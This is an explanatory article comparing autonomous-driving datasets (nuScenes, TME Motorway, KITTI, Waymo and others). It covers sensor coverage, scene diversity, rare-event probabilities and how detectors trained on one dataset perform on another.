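# Sensor Coverage and Scene Diversity in Autonomous-Driving Datasets

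## What a driving dataset records and how often rare events appear in it

Autonomous-driving datasets are recordings of road traffic that engineers use to train and test the software a vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings. They usually contain camera images, sometimes with distance measurements from laser or radio sensors, and labels marking the positions of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Universities and companies publish them so that researchers without an instrumented car can build perception systems and compare results on the same data. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) counts 265 of them, including some generated in simulators.

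Sensor coverage is what a dataset's sensors can measure around the car, and scene diversity is the variety of what happens there during recording. A dataset can be strong in one and weak in the other. The common claim that datasets with only cameras, a single sensor, or a handful of vehicles miss rare and complex traffic confuses the two. Judging a particular case requires some vocabulary and a little probability.

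### From the road to a labelled frame

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a good example because it describes in unusual detail how the self-driving company nuTonomy collected the dataset of the same name. The team drove two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore on routes planned to cover a mix of neighbourhoods, times of day and weather. Both cars had the same sensor suite, meaning the set of sensors on a recording vehicle with their positions and fields of view. The vehicle that carries the sensors is called the ego vehicle. The team kept 15 hours of the driving, or 242 km at an average of 16 km/h.

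The sensors in nuScenes run at different rates. Each second, the cameras take 12 images, the radars take 13 readings and the laser scanner completes 20 rotations. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so two sensors that record it at slightly different times will show it in different positions. To limit this error, the nuScenes team triggered each camera when the rotating laser swept past the centre of that camera's view. The resulting synchronized snapshot from all the sensors is called a frame.

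The team then picked 1,000 continuous 20-second scenes by hand, favoring busy intersections, construction sites, ambulances, animals and jaywalkers. These scenes total about five and a half of the 15 hours. Because of this selection, how often something appears in the dataset does not reflect how often it occurs on the street.

Annotators then labelled two frames per second. Each annotation consists of an object's category and a box with a position, width, length, height and heading. The nuScenes rule was to annotate objects that returned at least one laser or radar point. A pedestrian who is visible in the image but returns no points falls outside the rule, so the sensor suite limits the labels as well as the measurements.

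Because labelling is expensive, much of the raw data goes unlabelled. The survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists about 390,000 laser sweeps in nuScenes and 40,000 annotated frames, or roughly one sweep in ten. Industrial datasets have since grown much larger. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of how perception models improve with scale, used more than 50 million driving examples for training. It attributes the lack of earlier knowledge on this question to the "prohibitive cost" of collecting and labelling data.

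Finally, the makers divide the scenes into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they hold back. They have to keep all the frames from a scene in the same set, because two frames half a second apart are nearly identical, and a model could score well on one by having memorised the other. Even a careful split leaves both sets with the same cities, cars and sensors, so a good test score can hide a domain gap, which is the accuracy a model loses on data from a place, condition or sensor absent from its training. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, researchers at Waymo and Google called generalization within and between regions "crucial to the overall viability of the technology".

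### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that arrives from each direction. This is the richest information for telling an ambulance from a delivery van or reading a sign. But a pixel gives only direction, so software has to infer distance, which Caesar and colleagues describe as hard. Two cameras side by side make this easier, much as two eyes do.

A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The one on the nuScenes cars is accurate to about 2 cm and reaches 70 m. The points thin out quickly with distance. An annotated object can have as many as 12,000 points on it at 3 m, but at most about 100 at 80 m. A lidar also measures how strongly a surface reflects the pulses, but it does not record colour.

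Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. It measures speed using the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency when a wave bounces off a moving object, and the nuScenes radars measure speed to within 0.1 km/h. Radar also has a long range, typically 200 to 300 m, but its picture is very coarse, with up to 40 returns from an object at 10 m and up to 10 at 50 m.

Darkness weakens cameras, fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and radar is affected least. These differences are the main argument for sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate. But fusion does not always improve performance. Caesar and colleagues point out that PointPillars, which uses only lidar, performed about as well as the fusion methods of its day, and they took this as a sign that nobody had yet worked out how to combine the data properly.

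Most driving datasets do not let users choose between camera, lidar and radar data. Of the 265 datasets in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 93 include lidar. Radar makes up 5.31% of the survey's sensor entries, or about 19 datasets. Single cameras make up more than half of the entries because they are cheap. A dataset that gives users images but no lidar or radar measurements is camera-only, even if the car carried other sensors.

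### Scoring a detector

A detector is a model that finds objects in sensor data and draws a box around each. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 80/90, or 0.89. Its recall, the share of real objects that it found, is 80/100, or 0.80. Detectors attach a confidence score to every box, and a stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold moves from strict to lax, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

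The traditional test of whether a predicted box is correct is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that the predicted and annotated boxes share, divided by the total area or volume they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit.

The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Seen from above, a pedestrian might occupy a square 0.6 m across, and a predicted box 0.6 m to one side has an IoU of 0. The same error along the length of a 4.5 m car leaves an IoU of about 0.76. This affects camera-based detectors most because they tend to misjudge distance. Caesar and colleagues therefore dropped IoU and counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within a set distance of the true centre, averaging the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. As a result, AP from nuScenes and AP based on overlap are different quantities and should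 not be compared directly.

Whatever the matching rule, AP covers only the objects that annotators labelled in the test set. If none of those objects is an overturned lorry, a detector's inability to detect overturned lorries does not lower its AP.

### Coverage and diversity as separate properties

Sensor coverage includes the kinds of sensor on the vehicle, the directions they face and how far they reach. It also depends on which areas are labeled. KITTI, a pioneering dataset from 2012, has lidar, but its annotators labeled only objects in the frontal view, whereas nuScenes has labels in every direction around the vehicle.

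Scene diversity is harder to define and has several components. The number of vehicles and drivers matters because camera height varies between cars, and drivers differ in habits such as how closely they follow and which streets they take. A wider geographic range adds different road markings, vehicles, vegetation and traffic rules. Driving conditions also vary. In *Is it Safe to Drive?*, Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) divided these into explicit factors that a sensor can perceive directly, such as weather, light, road geometry, construction and traffic density, and implicit factors that an observer has to infer, chiefly what other road users intend to do. Guo et al. also found that most studies of behaviour looked at only one type of road user at a time.

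Numerical measures of diversity tend to leave out behaviour. Liu and colleagues score diversity by weather, time of day, type of road scene and number of cities or countries, but not by behaviour or number of drivers. The omission is understandable because few datasets report either, but a dataset could score well and still contain only cautious driving by trained staff.

A driving dataset can have more types of sensor than another but less varied scenes. In figures compiled by Caesar and colleagues, KITTI has lidar but only an hour and a half of driving, all in one German city and without night or rain. BDD100K is camera-only but has about 1,000 hours from New York and San Francisco, including both night and rain.

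The diversity a dataset needs depends on the driving system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times for which developers design the system. A shuttle that runs on one campus in daylight needs no data from snowstorms. Domains can also shrink, as Sataua (2026) showed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, which reported that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in.

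Any large domain has a long tail of objects and events that each occur rarely. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common one. The ratio in KITTI is 36 to 1, mostly because KITTI has 8 classes while nuScenes has 23, and coarse classes hide rare objects. Even with 23 classes, annotation counts capture rare objects but not rare events, so a car driving the wrong way down a one-way street is counted like any other car.

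### The chance of recording a rare event

Suppose an event happens on average λ times per kilometre and a fleet drives N kilometres. Cut the route into very short stretches of length d. Each stretch is free of the event with probability 1 − λd, and there are N/d stretches, so all of them are free with probability (1 − λd)^(N/d). As d shrinks this approaches exp(−λN). The chance of recording the event at least once is therefore

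P = 1 − exp(−λN).

A mattress might fall off the vehicle ahead once in 10,000 km, a rate chosen only for illustration. For the 242 km of nuScenes, λN is then 0.0242, and the probability P of recording at least one such event is about 2.4%. BDD100K has about 1,100 hours of driving, which would cover 44,000 km at an assumed 40 km/h. For that distance, λN is 4.4 and P is about 99%.

| Event occurs once in | Chance in 242 km | Chance in 44,000 km |
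|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 21% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 km | 2.4% | 99% |
| 100,000 km | 0.24% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.02% | 4.3% |

The larger collection probably includes events up to about 180 times rarer than the smaller one does, but it probably still misses events rarer than those. Even the events it does include may appear too few times to learn much from. In 44,000 km of driving, the expected number of falling mattresses is 4.4, and it would take a million kilometres to expect a hundred.

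The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate. Real events cluster, as jaywalking does outside stadiums, and in some places the rate is zero, so driving more miles there adds no examples. Waymo acknowledges on its safety data page that the cities covered there have no appreciable snowfall, so well over 200 million driverless miles include practically no driving in snow.

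The nuScenes team chose both its 242 km of driving and its scenes by hand, favoring unusual ones, so the chance of finding a given rare event in the dataset is higher than 2.4%. We can't tell how much higher without knowing how much driving the team discarded. Searching existing recordings for rare scenes takes less effort than driving further, but it works only if the recordings already contain them.

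An event also has to happen where the sensors point. If they record only a share q of occurrences, the rate in the formula becomes qλ. For a narrow forward camera and events on all sides, an illustrative q of 0.25 lowers the 99% in the example to 67%. Driving four times as far could make up the loss, as could adding cameras. But driving farther does not help if the event is in view and the sensor cannot measure what matters, such as the distance to a dark trailer at night.

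### Why frames are not independent

Dataset makers often give size in frames or boxes, but consecutive frames look much alike. nuScenes has 40,000 annotated frames, 40 from each of its 1,000 scenes. At the recording cars' average speed, a scene covers about 90 m of road, and consecutive annotated frames are about 2 m apart. The weather and most of the parked cars stay the same throughout a scene.

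Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters like this. If n is the number of frames, m the number in each scene and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same scene, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. With an illustrative ρ of 0.9, it is 1 + 39 × 0.9 = 36.1, so the 40,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,100 independent frames. At ρ = 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 1,950, and at ρ = 1 to exactly 1,000, one per scene. The value of ρ depends on the quantity being measured; it is close to 1 for weather and must be much lower for the position of a passing cyclist.

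Labelling more frames per second hardly helps. Annotating ten frames a second instead of two would give nuScenes 200,000 frames, but at ρ = 0.9 their effective number would rise only from 1,108 to 1,110. Caesar and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that they could reliably interpolate the labels between annotated frames. The Waymo Open Dataset has about 12 million boxes against 1.4 million in nuScenes for a similar length of driving, and Caesar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Waymo's higher annotation rate.

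Even 1,100 is probably too high at that correlation, because the formula treats the scenes as independent, but they come from 84 recording sessions, about 12 scenes per session, made with two cars in a few districts. The extra frames add very little evidence about what else happens on the road, though they are useful for detection. The nuScenes team improved detection by using successive lidar sweeps, which give a denser point cloud and show how things move.

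### How much driving a test needs

Even a modest dataset contains many examples of common objects. An average annotated frame in nuScenes contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so 40,000 frames contain about 800,000 vehicle boxes, which is plenty for training even if many of them show the same cars. Showing that a system rarely fails is a different problem, because the evidence is the absence of failures.

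If a system drives N kilometres without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/N per kilometre with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with failure rate λ has probability exp(−λN) of driving N kilometres without a failure, and this drops to 5% when λN is about 3. A failure-free run of 242 km therefore shows only that failures happen less than about once every 80 km. Lowering that bound to once every 10,000 km takes 30,000 km without a failure.

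*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. This would take a hundred vehicles twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The death rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which lowers the required distance to 272 million miles.

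That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. More frequent outcomes take far fewer miles to test. For crashes of any severity, the minimum is 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence alongside road miles, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

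At the time of the RAND study, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND minimum. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities in the areas where it drives. The RAND threshold uses a national fatality rate for all roads, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the same districts. Waymo's total also combines miles from many software versions, so fewer miles are available for testing the latest version alone.

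## TME Motorway, 27 minutes of video labelled by a laser scanner

TME Motorway contains about 27 minutes of driving, far less than Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Toyota Motor Europe and the Czech Technical University in Prague released it in 2012, the same year as KITTI. Caraffi, Vojíř and colleagues introduced it in *A System for Real-time Detection and Tracking of Vehicles* (2012) to test their own software. They knew of only one public dataset with labelled motorway video, and its two motorway sequences lasted a minute in total.

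The team and VisLab at the University of Parma recorded on motorways in northern Italy in December 2011, using a single test car called BRAiVE. They selected 28 clips, averaging about a minute each, to keep the download to a reasonable size. The clips vary in traffic, number of lanes, curvature and light, and cover most of the conditions in the full recording. The "daylight" subset includes shadows on the road, and in the "sunset" subset the car faces the sun or drives at dusk.

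Two cameras side by side took 20 images a second, producing more than 30,000 frames. For slow-changing conditions such as the weather, these are equivalent to only 31 independent frames after correcting for clustering, again with a correlation of 0.9.

The cameras have a horizontal field of view of 32°, which leaves out everything beside or behind the ego vehicle. At a distance d the picture covers a width of 2d·tan(16°), or 5.7 m at 10 m. If lanes are 3.75 m wide and every car keeps to the middle of its lane, an overtaking car starts to enter the picture about 10 m ahead of the camera, and its whole rear is visible from about 16 m.

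The paper, the slides from Caraffi and colleagues' 2012 conference talk and the download page don't give the number of drivers. It was probably small, since the recordings were made with one car in one month, but no source confirms this. Later teams have sometimes reported the number for their own datasets. Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues (2019) state in *The PREVENTION dataset* that three people drove the car, mostly on highways around Madrid, and were told to follow the traffic rules.

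BRAiVE also carried a laser scanner, but the release does not include the scans. Toyota Motor Europe's page for the *TME Motorway dataset* offers the images from both cameras, the vehicle annotations and the evaluation code, with the car's own motion and the image timestamps available on request. TME Motorway is therefore a camera-only dataset in the sense used here, although its annotations include 3D positions from the scanner.

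### The case for one camera on a motorway

Caraffi and colleagues chose a single camera because it is cheap, light and robust and uses little energy. It would fit on a motorbike or bicycle, and a car could carry several, each facing a different way. They acknowledged that cameras struggle in fog and against the sun, but considered these weaknesses well understood because human drivers have similar ones. That similarity may make the camera's failures easier to predict, but it doesn't reduce them. Their software used only the right-hand camera, at 10 images a second, so it lacked the distance information that a stereo pair provides.

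They chose the motorway because it simplifies the task. It has no pedestrians or oncoming vehicles, the surface is uniform and well marked, bends are gentle and slopes change slowly. In their slides, they call detection there an "easy" problem (the quotation marks are theirs), since the software only has to recognise the rear of a rigid object. The remaining difficulties are the many trucks, occasional dense traffic and the high speed of some vehicles.

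### From laser points to boxes in the image

Drawing boxes by hand on 30,000 frames would have been tedious, especially in heavy traffic, and would not have given the vehicles' positions in 3D. The team used the laser scanner to produce most of the labels automatically, in roughly these steps:

1. A scanner made by the company Ibeo, mounted at the centre of the front bumper, swept the road in four layers 12.5 times a second.
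2. An algorithm searched the resulting points for surfaces perpendicular to the driving direction, such as the back of a car.
3. The software projected each detected vehicle into the camera image, using the fixed positions of the two sensors and the assumption that the road is flat.
4. It tracked each vehicle from scan to scan under one identity number and interpolated its position for images taken between scans. Scans came every 80 milliseconds and images every 50, so at most one image in eight could coincide with a scan.
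5. It used the ego vehicle's motion to work out which objects were moving, which removed road signs about as wide as a vehicle. People then tagged stopped vehicles and deleted the few remaining false detections.
6. It estimated each vehicle's width from the whole period of observation and classed it as a car or, above 2.1 m, a truck.

The width rule works in the vast majority of cases, according to Caraffi and colleagues. This is plausible, since European lorries are up to 2.55 m wide and most cars are under 2 m. But the two classes only separate narrow vehicles from wide ones, so a coach counts as a truck.

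The flat-ground assumption causes more trouble. The scanner gives a vehicle's distance and sideways position, but placing the box at the right height in the image also requires the camera's angle to the road. When the ego vehicle brakes or hits a bump, its nose tips and every box shifts. Given the field of view and the image width of 1,024 pixels, one degree of tilt moves a box by about 31 pixels. A car 1.5 m tall at 50 m is about 54 pixels high, so its box would be off by more than half its height.

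To compensate, Caraffi and colleagues tried different tilt angles for each frame and kept the one at which the labels best matched the detections. This is practical, but it adjusts the labels using the output of the system they are used to evaluate. Every vehicle in a frame gets the same angle, which limits the system's advantage in busy traffic. With only one vehicle in view, the correction could hide most of a vertical error in the detection.

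### Scoring with imprecise labels

Ordinary intersection over union would punish a detector for errors in these labels, so the team devised its own overlap score:

O = Ow² · Ox · √Oy

Ow is the smaller of the detected and labelled widths divided by the larger. Ox is the horizontal overlap of the two boxes divided by the smaller width, and Oy is the vertical overlap divided by the smaller height. A detection counts as correct if O is at least 0.35, a threshold the team set after looking at experimental results.

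The exponents reflect how much the team trusted each measurement. Width is the most reliable because it is based on the whole time the vehicle was in view. It is squared to approximate area, since the scanner cannot measure height. Vertical position is the least reliable, and the square root reduces its effect.

Two hypothetical detections can be compared with a label 50 pixels wide and 45 high. The first is about the right size but much too high or too low. The second lies entirely inside the label but is much too small, as might happen if a detector responded to part of a truck.

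| | First detection | Second detection |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 46 × 42 | 28 × 26 |
| Overlap with the label | 40 × 21 | 28 × 26 |
| Ow | 46/50 = 0.92 | 28/50 = 0.56 |
| Ox | 40/46 = 0.87 | 1 |
| Oy | 21/42 = 0.50 | 1 |
| O | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Result | match | miss |
| IoU, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.32 |

IoU would rank the two in the opposite order. Under the team's score, a box in the right place must be at least 59% as wide as the label, because 0.59² is about 0.35. A box with the right width and horizontal position needs a vertical overlap of only 12%. A miss also counts as two errors, an undetected vehicle and a false detection.

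### What the scanner could not see

The labels include no motorbikes, because motorbikes return too few laser points. Missing a motorbike in the video does not lower a detector's score, and detecting one counts as a false positive. The cameras may well have recorded motorbikes clearly, but the annotations cannot be used to test whether a system detects them.

Automatic labelling need not leave this gap. TU Braunschweig's *Labeled Laser Scans*, a later dataset with 32,500 automatically labelled scans and three times as many images, includes motorbikes among its seven classes. Izquierdo and colleagues got motorcycle labels by running a neural network on the camera images. TU Braunschweig also found that networks trained on automatic labels can do about as well as those trained on manual ones. That is encouraging for training, where some errors average out, but a test set that omits a class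 cannot measure performance on it, however large the set is.

The labels also become unreliable beyond 60 to 70 m, where a vehicle returns fewer than three laser points. At Italy's motorway speed limit of 130 km/h, a car covers 72 m in two seconds, so even a vehicle two seconds ahead is at the edge of the usable range. The camera-based detector can work at longer distances, because its smallest search window is 26 pixels wide and, by the same geometry as before, a car 1.8 m wide shrinks to that size only at about 124 m. Caraffi and colleagues report that their system visibly outperformed the labels on distant vehicles, but they could not measure by how much.

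*A Multimodal, Full-Surround Vehicular Testbed for Naturalistic Studies and Benchmarking* (Rangesh, Yuen and colleagues, 2017) describes a car fitted with six four-layer Ibeo scanners and gives their range as 200 m. However, a scanner's nominal range can be a poor guide to its range in practice. Izquierdo and colleagues used a 32-layer scanner with a nominal range of 100 m, but it reached about 70 m in practice, except for tall vehicles such as trucks and buses.

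The sensors were also mounted in different places, the scanner in the bumper and the camera in the top right corner of the windscreen. A car ahead could therefore block the scanner's view of a vehicle that was visible to the camera, and a correct detection of that vehicle would count as false. If the camera's view was blocked instead, the detector would be penalised for missing a vehicle that didn't appear in its image. The team tried to exclude both cases from the statistics by treating each vehicle as a flat upright surface facing the camera. This handles most cases in the dataset, but it ignores the length and orientation of the blocking vehicle.

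Some tests are impossible even for vehicles that both sensors detected. The scanner's coarse angular resolution makes the boxes jump sideways, so the labels are unsuitable for measuring how precisely a tracker follows a car. The labels also omit vehicle length, and their heights are largely arbitrary. When the ego vehicle pitches, a target can vanish briefly and return under a new identity number, which complicates testing whether software keeps track of the same vehicle.

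### How the single-camera system did

The system scans the image for vehicle rears, follows each one with a set of small trackers, and learns what each vehicle looks like so that it can find it again after losing it. It ran in real time on one processor core. Within the range where the labels are reliable, Caraffi and colleagues describe precision and recall for cars as excellent, with few false positives for vehicles more than 60 pixels wide.

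Recall fell to about 0.8 for the closest vehicles, which ought to be the easiest to detect. Caraffi and colleagues attribute this to the system's delay in confirming a vehicle. To avoid false alarms, the system waits for three positive detections in five runs of the detector. The detector runs on every third frame, so confirmation can take 0.9 seconds even if the first three runs all detect the vehicle. An overtaking car travelling 30 km/h faster than the ego vehicle gains 7.5 m in that time. If its rear comes fully into view at 16 m, it may be almost 24 m ahead before the system reports it. The narrow field of view probably makes this worse, since a wider lens would have shown the car earlier.

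Results for trucks were weaker because the detector had seen too few of them in training. The slides describe its training set as 5,000 images of cars "and a few trucks", and the team proposed adding trucks or running a separate truck detector. The training images were separate from the motorway clips, which contain plenty of trucks. More varied training images might have fixed the problem, but a better sensor would not have. The test revealed the weakness only because the clips included trucks and the scanner could label them.

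### Events missing from 27 minutes of motorway

A motorway dataset leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, junctions, traffic lights and oncoming cars by design, and most of these omissions are reasonable for a system meant only for motorways. TME Motorway's other gaps are harder to justify, because motorway driving also involves darkness, snow, crashes and roadworks. The dataset has no night subset, and its recordings come from one region in one month.

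The dataset's small size also makes it unlikely to include rare events. At an assumed average of 110 km/h, 27 minutes covers about 50 km of road. A random stretch of that length has about a 5% chance of including an event that happens once in 1,000 km, compared with 42% for the 540 km that Izquierdo and colleagues recorded. The TME team picked its clips from a longer recording for variety in traffic, road and light. It does not mention looking for unusual events, so the selection may not have raised the odds.

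A well-chosen route can add more scene diversity than a longer drive. *WorkIng* (2026) covers only 32 km, but its route was planned around a highway construction zone where a whole carriageway was closed and traffic had to cross over. It was recorded by day and by night, about a week apart, while the site was changing. The dataset includes lane reductions, several types of barrier and more than 12,000 frames with human annotations. Such a stretch is still a motorway, but it lacks the order that Caraffi and colleagues described.

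### Descriptions in later papers

Later surveys mention TME Motorway briefly, if at all. Guo and colleagues list it as 28 videos from northern Italy, suitable for detecting and tracking objects. They mark separate training and test sets and benchmark results for KITTI, but not for TME Motorway. Without a fixed split, research groups can report results on different clips, which makes the results hard to compare.

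Kang, Yin and Berger (2019), in *Test Your Self-Driving Algorithm*, leave TME Motorway out of their survey of 37 datasets, although it seems to meet their criteria of open access and camera, lidar or radar data from public roads. They found that most datasets concentrate on urban traffic in daylight and sunshine, so a motorway dataset with a sunset subset would have added variety. Bogdoll (2023), in *A list of datasets on ad-datasets*, does include it, as one of 256 entries.

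Rangesh and colleagues tick both "LiDAR" and "Long Term Sequences" for TME Motorway in a comparison table, and this is the description most likely to mislead. The car did carry a LiDAR, but a researcher who downloaded the dataset to work on sensor fusion would find no point clouds. "Long Term Sequences" is a generous label because the clips average about a minute.

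## KITTI, one car in one German city

Unlike TME Motorway, KITTI includes the laser data. Researchers from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago recorded the dataset with one VW Passat estate car in and around Karlsruhe, a mid-sized German city. The car had a strong sensor suite for its day, but the recordings have little variety in place, season or weather. Because KITTI became so popular, later teams tested how detectors trained on it performed elsewhere. The detectors did badly, though the narrow range of scenes only partly explains why.

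### Five days of recording

The KITTI car, described in *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013), had two greyscale and two colour cameras on its roof. They faced forward with a horizontal field of view of about 90°, compared with 32° for TME Motorway. Each type formed a stereo pair, with lenses 54 cm apart. A lidar with 64 laser beams rotated ten times a second and returned about 1.3 million points per second, accurate to 2 cm. A combined satellite and inertial unit (GPS/IMU) tracked the car's position and motion. A switch under the lidar triggered the cameras whenever the laser faced forward. The nuScenes team later synchronized its sensors in a similar way.

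The team recorded six hours of traffic and published about a quarter of it, mainly the parts with labels. All the raw data come from daytime drives on 26, 28, 29 and 30 September and 3 October 2011. The team left out drives without a satellite signal and removed badly lit scenes such as tunnels from two of its tests.

In *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Feng, Haase-Schütz and colleagues call the diversity of KITTI's recording conditions relatively low and describe the days as sunny, though Geiger and his co-authors also mention cloudy conditions. Geiger's team planned to add recordings at night, in tunnels, and in fog or rain. KITTI's public changelog, which runs to 2021, lists many new tasks and some harder sequences, but no such recordings.

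Hired annotators drew the 3D boxes by hand, using software that showed the laser points next to the camera images. Labelling by hand avoided most of the trouble that TME Motorway had with automatic labels. The annotators labelled only the frontal view, so about three quarters of the lidar's circular scan has no labels.

### How it became the standard

When Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun introduced KITTI in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012), they found that existing datasets for object detection either lacked accurate 3D information or were unrealistic. For stereo vision, the leading test was Middlebury, a set of 38 laboratory images. KITTI's first result was a domain gap between the two, as methods that ranked high on Middlebury did badly on KITTI's road scenes. One of them got the depth wrong for a third of the pixels it was scored on, while the best method on KITTI got about 5% wrong.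 Geiger and his colleagues suspected that developers had overfitted their methods to a few laboratory images.

The object detection test, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in total. An algorithm picked the images one at a time. Given the set X chosen so far, it added the image x with the highest value of

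α · n(x) + (1/C) Σ H_c(X ∪ x)

Here n(x) is the number of unobstructed objects in the image, α is a weight and C is the number of object classes. H_c is the entropy of the headings of objects in class c, which is highest when they face all directions equally often. The rule favours busy images with cars at every angle, which is sensible for testing how well software estimates a car's heading. It does not favour unusual events, and no rule could have selected a snowstorm because the recordings came from five autumn days.

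KITTI also attracted researchers because its competition was fair. Research groups upload their results, and a server scores them against labels that the organisers keep secret. The organisers also published the scoring code and limited each group's submissions, at first to one every 72 hours and since 2016 to three a month. The limit makes it harder to tune a method to the test set by trial and error. The organisers kept adding tasks, including tracking in 2013 and 3D detection in 2017, so one set of recordings served several research communities.

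Cyber Valley's *Andreas Geiger wins Longuet-Higgins prize* reports that KITTI had more than 24,500 registered users and 28,500 submissions by 2022. The jury for an earlier award credited KITTI with providing "both data and a benchmark", according to Cyber Valley's *Andreas Geiger honored with Everingham Prize*.

By March 2026, the top entry for detecting cars in KITTI's images had an average precision of 98.06% at moderate difficulty, and the hundredth-ranked entry had 94.77%. There is little left to improve on this task. But the test images were recorded by the same car in the same city as the training images, so even a perfect score would not show how well a detector works in another city, such as Phoenix.

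### Every pairing of five datasets

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, tested how well detectors trained on one dataset work on data from other places. They used KITTI and four lidar datasets recorded mostly in the United States: Argoverse, from Miami and Pittsburgh; nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore; Lyft Level 5, from Palo Alto; and the Waymo Open Dataset, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each dataset and tested every resulting model on all five. PointRCNN works on individual laser points, while PIXOR first sorts the points into a grid. Neither uses camera images.

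To make the results comparable, the team converted everything to KITTI's format and kept only cars in the front camera's view within 70 m. KITTI defines difficulty partly by an object's height in pixels, which depends on the camera, so they replaced this with distance. Easy cases were fully visible cars within 30 m. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.7.

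The table gives PointRCNN's average precision on easy cases, as a percentage. The first number in each cell is for 3D boxes, and the number in brackets is for the same boxes seen from above, so errors in height don't count.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 (88.0) | 27.7 (55.8) | 13.3 (47.4) | 51.8 (81.7) | 11.9 (45.2) |
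| Argoverse | 33.9 (69.5) | 57.8 (79.2) | 21.8 (52.5) | 67.4 (86.9) | 40.2 (83.8) |
| nuScenes | 13.4 (49.7) | 21.8 (73.2) | 38.1 (73.4) | 38.2 (89.0) | 36.7 (78.8) |
| Lyft | 39.4 (74.3) | 45.8 (77.1) | 23.9 (63.5) | 87.3 (90.2) | 64.7 (87.0) |
| Waymo | 13.1 (51.9) | 42.6 (76.4) | 21.6 (55.5) | 74.5 (87.9) | 85.3 (90.1) |

On Waymo's data, the model trained on KITTI scored 11.9, while a model trained on Waymo scored 85.3. PIXOR, which the team evaluated only in bird's-eye view, scored 28.3 when trained on KITTI and 87.2 when trained on Waymo.

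The table gives only mixed support to the idea that KITTI's lack of diversity is to blame, though Wang and colleagues suggest that its data might be too limited. The Waymo data include night, rain and three cities, yet the model trained on them did almost as badly on KITTI as the KITTI model did on Waymo. The Lyft data, like KITTI's, contain no night or rain and come from a single area, yet in 3D the Lyft model did better on each of the other four datasets than any other model not trained on that dataset. KITTI also had a disadvantage unrelated to diversity, because its training set for this experiment had 3,712 images, while the others had between 11,000 and just over 13,000.

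### Right car, wrong box

The score of 11.9 reflects badly drawn boxes rather than missed cars. Wang and colleagues relaxed the IoU threshold on KITTI's validation images, and once it fell below about 0.4, the models trained on the other four datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

The most common error was in box size, because the detectors tended to draw boxes as big as the cars in their training data, and KITTI's cars are small. The average annotated car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, but 4.80 m by 2.11 m by 1.79 m in Waymo's data. Lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to use its training data to estimate where the far end is. Cars in Karlsruhe are a poor guide to vehicles in the United States, where the best-selling model was a pickup more than 5 m long.

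Overlap in 3D is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose a predicted box has exactly the right centre and heading but is 12% too small in each dimension. It lies entirely inside the true box, so its IoU is simply the ratio of the volumes:

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68

That fails the 0.7 threshold. On an average Waymo car, the error in length would be 58 cm. Seen from above, the same box has an IoU of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 and passes, which helps explain why the bracketed scores in the table are much higher. A box of KITTI's average size, perfectly centred on a car of Waymo's average size, would have an IoU of 0.53 in 3D and 0.62 from above.

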